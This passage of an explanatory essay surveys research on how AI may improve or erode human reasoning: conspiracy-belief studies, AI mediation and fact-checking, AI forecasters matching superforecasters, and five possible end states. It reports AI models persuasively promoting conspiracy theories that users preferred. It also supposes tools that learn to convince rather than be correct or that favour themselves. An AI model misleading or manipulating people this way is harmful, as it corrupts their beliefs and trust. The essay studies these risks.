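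The fourth premise matters most. In the past, a government that wanted to mislead its people needed censors, writers and informers, and the more it lied, the fewer of them were willing to help. AI could do their work without objecting. Institutions also had decades to adapt to earlier media, but they may have less time to adapt to AI.

A simple equation, which is not Forethought's, shows how much depends on this. Let *x* be how far a society's reasoning is above or below its usual level, *g* the rate at which the loops amplify the difference, and *c* the rate at which people correct it:

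dx/dt = (g − c)x

Suppose that before AI, *g* was 0.2 a year and *c* was 0.3. Any improvement or decline would then shrink by half in about seven years. If AI raises *g* to 0.4 and leaves *c* unchanged, the change doubles about every seven years instead, and if AI raises *g* to 0.7, the change doubles in less than two. But if AI doubles both rates, society returns to normal twice as fast as before. So for changes to grow rather than fade, AI has to strengthen the loops a good deal more than it strengthens correction.

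Forethought assumes that it will, but allows for exceptions. In one of its sketches, people drift into closed AI bubbles, their colleagues drift into similar ones, and regulators act too late. In another, people start using software that traces where a claim came from and highlights manipulative language. Politicians respond by using subtler language, but the origin of a claim is hard to fake, so the public is still better off.

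Forethought also accepts that there are limits to how good or bad human reasoning can get. Some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to predict, although people are probably nowhere near that upper limit yet. There is a lower limit because people aren't infinitely gullible and keep encountering evidence. A man who can't climb his stairs six months after a knee operation knows that something is wrong, even if his chatbot says otherwise. That limit is much lower for beliefs about things that don't directly affect the person, such as a distant war. Forethought worries that AI could lower it further by coming between people and outside sources of truth.

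The argument makes a wider range of outcomes plausible but doesn't show that the extremes are likely. It also assumes that reasoning improves or declines as a whole, when people could easily get better at predicting elections and worse at diagnosing knee problems.

### Why early choices could matter

In *What's important in AI for epistemics*, Finnveden gives five reasons to expect path dependence. One is that political and self-serving motives already make people reason worse than they could, and those motives won't disappear by themselves. His version of the feedback loop is more hopeful than Forethought's, because he thinks people often choose to learn the truth when given a clear choice. The problem, in his view, arises when they reason too poorly to see which method would lead to the truth.

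His other three reasons are about timing: whether people commit to a method before they know whose beliefs it will contradict, whether AI companies invest early in forecasting and analysis, and who gets good advice first.

The point about commitment seems the strongest because it describes an opportunity that closes. Companies can at least partly make up for late investment by spending more later, but a political party can't forget an AI forecaster's prediction that its policy will fail.

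Finnveden also sees a drawback to having good AI systems. If people hand them every decision that affects their own power, they no longer lose anything by holding foolish beliefs, so they have less incentive to reason well.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can improve beliefs comes from people who believe in conspiracies. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 of them explain a theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by about 20 percent, so someone who had been 80 percent sure would typically end up at about 64 percent. The effect lasted at least two months, whereas most of the effect of political persuasion fades in that time.

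*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why this works by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, when its answers were half as long, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. People apparently changed their minds because of the evidence, so a person with the same evidence might be as persuasive as the AI.

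The method also works on new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial views of these events. Those who discussed these views with an AI believed them less afterwards than those who read a fact sheet or talked about something else. So, contrary to the fourth premise, correction can sometimes happen within days if believers agree to the conversation. There was only suggestive evidence that the conversations made people less prone to other conspiracy theories a month or two later.

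AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it can weaken it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of the four experiments.

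| AI | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

People also preferred the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, compared with people who heard the case against the theory, those who heard the case for it rated the AI's arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward. Both groups considered their AI about equally unbiased. This supports the premise that people with false beliefs can't tell which tools are making things worse, although the misleading AI may have seemed friendlier simply because it agreed with a theory they already partly believed.

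Other results were more encouraging. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Arguments against a theory clearly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguments for it had little effect. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

The last row of the table matters most for how human reasoning could end up. An instruction to be accurate removed roughly two thirds of the AI's power to mislead people but barely reduced its power to correct them. True arguments for false theories are hard to find, so an honest AI favours the truth even when its user doesn't. However, the company that writes the AI's instructions can choose to leave this one out.

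### Deliberation and fact-checking

AI can also help groups find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, who discussed divisive political questions in small groups. Each person wrote down an opinion, and an AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it using the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, but an AI can mediate for thousands of groups at once. However, a group can still agree on something false.

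AI fact-checking has a mixed record. In an experiment published in 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines, some with ChatGPT's verdict attached. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its verdicts, unlike human fact-checks, did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. The model dates from early 2023, so a current one would make fewer mistakes, but people might also trust it more when it was wrong.

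On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users write corrections to misleading posts, and readers see a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut later reposts by almost half, though late notes reduced reposts much less. Since 2025, X has also let AI programs draft notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, because it speeds up drafting, the slow part, without requiring anyone to trust the AI.

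### AI forecasters catch up

AI has made its clearest progress in forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. On its scale, where zero means a tie, the AI team was 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

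Four of the professionals still beat every individual program. The choice of program matters a lot. A team of all 274 programs was 12 points behind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them since.

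Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. Its forecasters normally work in teams and update their predictions, but those in the test worked mostly alone and seldom updated. It also suspects some AI systems of copying the betting markets, since one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. These are good objections to that test, but they apply less well to the Metaculus contest, which uses new human forecasts each season. Good Judgment wrote that professionals were winning there "by a large margin", but by September Metaculus had published *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

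The forecaster Robert de Neufville also changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that an AI program was leading the Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the result, but the rankings are public.

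AI forecasts would be less useful to a health minister than their scores suggest. She wants to know how many people will need new knees next year, but also how that number would change if she paid for more physiotherapy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier, and that nobody has measured this properly since.

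Questions about causes are harder still. If regions that pay for physiotherapy have fewer operations, that may be because their people were healthier to begin with. Nobody can rerun history to find out, so the institute is testing AI on a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. In November, Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. One miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5 percent chance do happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months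 of progress more than AI experts did. Leaders who relied on superforecasters to judge how much time they had would have overestimated it.

### When building is easy and trust is not

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that good tools for reasoning will soon be easy to build. As AI takes over research and programming, anyone who can pay for enough computing power will be able to build an AI forecaster, fact-checker or adviser. The hard part will then be making these tools trustworthy and getting people to trust the ones that are.

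An AI tool could be wrong in ways nobody can detect. Developers can train a forecasting tool against what happened, but they have no set of correct answers to show whether a philosophical argument is sound. If they reward the arguments that people find helpful, the tool may learn to be convincing instead of correct. In Forethought's example of digital minds, a persuasive but mistaken tool could lead people to hand the future to machines that have no feelings, or to mistreat machines that do.

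The other danger is that people settle on a mediocre tool because it came first. People trust and adopt tools that others already use, and a popular fact-checker could keep recommending itself over better rivals. Forethought considers this the main risk for tools that track misinformation. It still favours early release, because some tool will come first anyway, and it might as well come from someone who worries about this risk.

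*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a more pessimistic essay, doubts that track records can solve this. It argues that a record takes time to build, and that people will have little time if AI compresses a century of change into a decade. People may also reject a good record if it contradicts their whole view of the world, as many have rejected evolution. The author later called the language overly dramatic and put only 30 percent confidence in the specific claims. One reader asked why anybody would ignore an AI with a perfect record, and pointed out that people mostly hold wild beliefs where being wrong has no consequences for them, while nearly everyone knows which side of the road to drive on.

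The forecasting contests suggest that a year or two is enough to build a record on short-term questions. A record on ten-year forecasts would normally take ten years, but developers could train a model only on text from before 2010, ask it about 2020, and score the answers immediately. They would need to make sure that the training data included no later text.

Trust in AI tools also depends on who checks them. Forethought wants tools that outsiders can audit, and suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives could test tools that only rich companies can afford to build. Finnveden suggests that groups with opposing politics should check the same AI, or each train a truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. He also proposes testing whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with a chatbot, which could reveal whether the chatbot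 misleads people with true statements.

### Five places it could end up

These possibilities lead to at least five end states. They differ in what people can still check, understand and decide for themselves.

| End state | Who can check claims | Who understands the reasons | Who decides | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad improvement | Most people, with good tools | Experts, and most people on matters that affect them | People, through institutions that answer to them | Complacency, or better methods of deception |
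| Unplanned decline | A shrinking number of experts | Fewer people in each generation | People in name, though they mostly accept what AI suggests | Failures that nobody can ignore, while teachers and records remain |
| Deliberate distortion | Mainly outsiders, such as foreign journalists | Hardly anyone, perhaps not even the rulers | Whoever controls the main AI systems | Defectors, outside information or a change of rulers |
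| Informed elite, misled public | The elite | The elite | The elite | A split in the elite, or equally good AI for everyone else |
| Accurate AI, little human understanding | Other AI systems; people can check only some results | Hardly anyone | People who follow AI advice, or AI itself | A long effort to explain what AI has found |

If human reasoning improved broadly, the man with the bad knee could click on a clinic's claim about surgery and see the trial behind it, who paid for the trial, and how often the clinic's earlier claims had proved correct. He would still be uncertain, because no tool can tell him exactly how his own knee will heal.

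Human reasoning could decline without anyone intending it. Even if every hospital, school and newspaper made reasonable choices, a person might end up with a confident AI answer that nobody around them could assess. Shared knowledge might shrink, or people might divide into camps that each trust a different AI.

People who deliberately distort information can be misled by it themselves. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist. The government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Forethought expects something similar if rulers' own AI systems learn from false information the rulers have spread.

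An elite could avoid this by keeping a separate, accurate source for itself. China's state news agency has long written confidential reports for officials about events it doesn't report to the public. AI forecasting creates a commercial motive for the same secrecy. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says a founder told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. Such profits would vanish if everyone had the same forecasts. But Alexander estimated in November that ordinary chatbots were only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, so an elite would also have to keep good AI away from everyone else. Forethought says it doesn't know whether rulers are more likely to stay well informed or to deceive themselves.

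If AI were accurate, people might live very well while understanding little. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* compares this to flying, since most passengers trust aeroplanes without knowing how they work. But engineers do know, which weakens the comparison. If the man's AI recommended an unusual operation that no surgeon could explain, and such operations nearly always succeeded, he would probably be right to have one. But people couldn't tell whether the AI was pursuing quite the right goal, such as a knee that suits the life he wants and not just one that scores well on a test. They would also struggle to correct the AI, because they would first have to regain the knowledge behind its advice.

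A real society would probably see a mixture of these outcomes. Forecasts could improve everywhere while one government distorted its country's history and doctors in another country forgot how to diagnose disease. If current trends continue, accurate AI with little human understanding seems most likely in technical subjects, because AI improves fastest where it can check its own answers, and because people have less and less need to follow the reasoning. In politics and ethics, where answers are hard to check, decline and distortion seem to be the greater dangers.

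### How fast people and organisations change

All this could happen over two years or over fifty. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but trials on patients still take years.

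They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. If the gap lasts, organisations will still need people with good judgment and will have a reason to keep training them.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a longer case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The transition to electricity was slow. The historian Paul David showed that American factories got most of the benefit of electric motors only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

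If AI follows that pattern, there is more time to correct course than Forethought fears. Hospitals would come to depend on AI over decades, and the first to lose important skills could serve as a warning to the rest. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. They would use the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that it can better withstand harm when prevention fails. They consider resilience the most neglected part of managing AI's risks.

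The argument has two weaknesses when applied to reasoning. People can believe what a chatbot says without first reorganizing a workplace, and they have adopted chatbots quickly. ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users in about four years, so habits of thought can change long before hospitals and ministries do.

Slow organisations are also slow to repair damage. They lower both the rate of correction and the rate of amplification in the equation, and the outcome depends on the difference between the two. A medical school that decided today to teach more diagnosis without AI might need ten years to produce its first fully trained surgeons under the new rules, while an AI company can change what a billion people see overnight.
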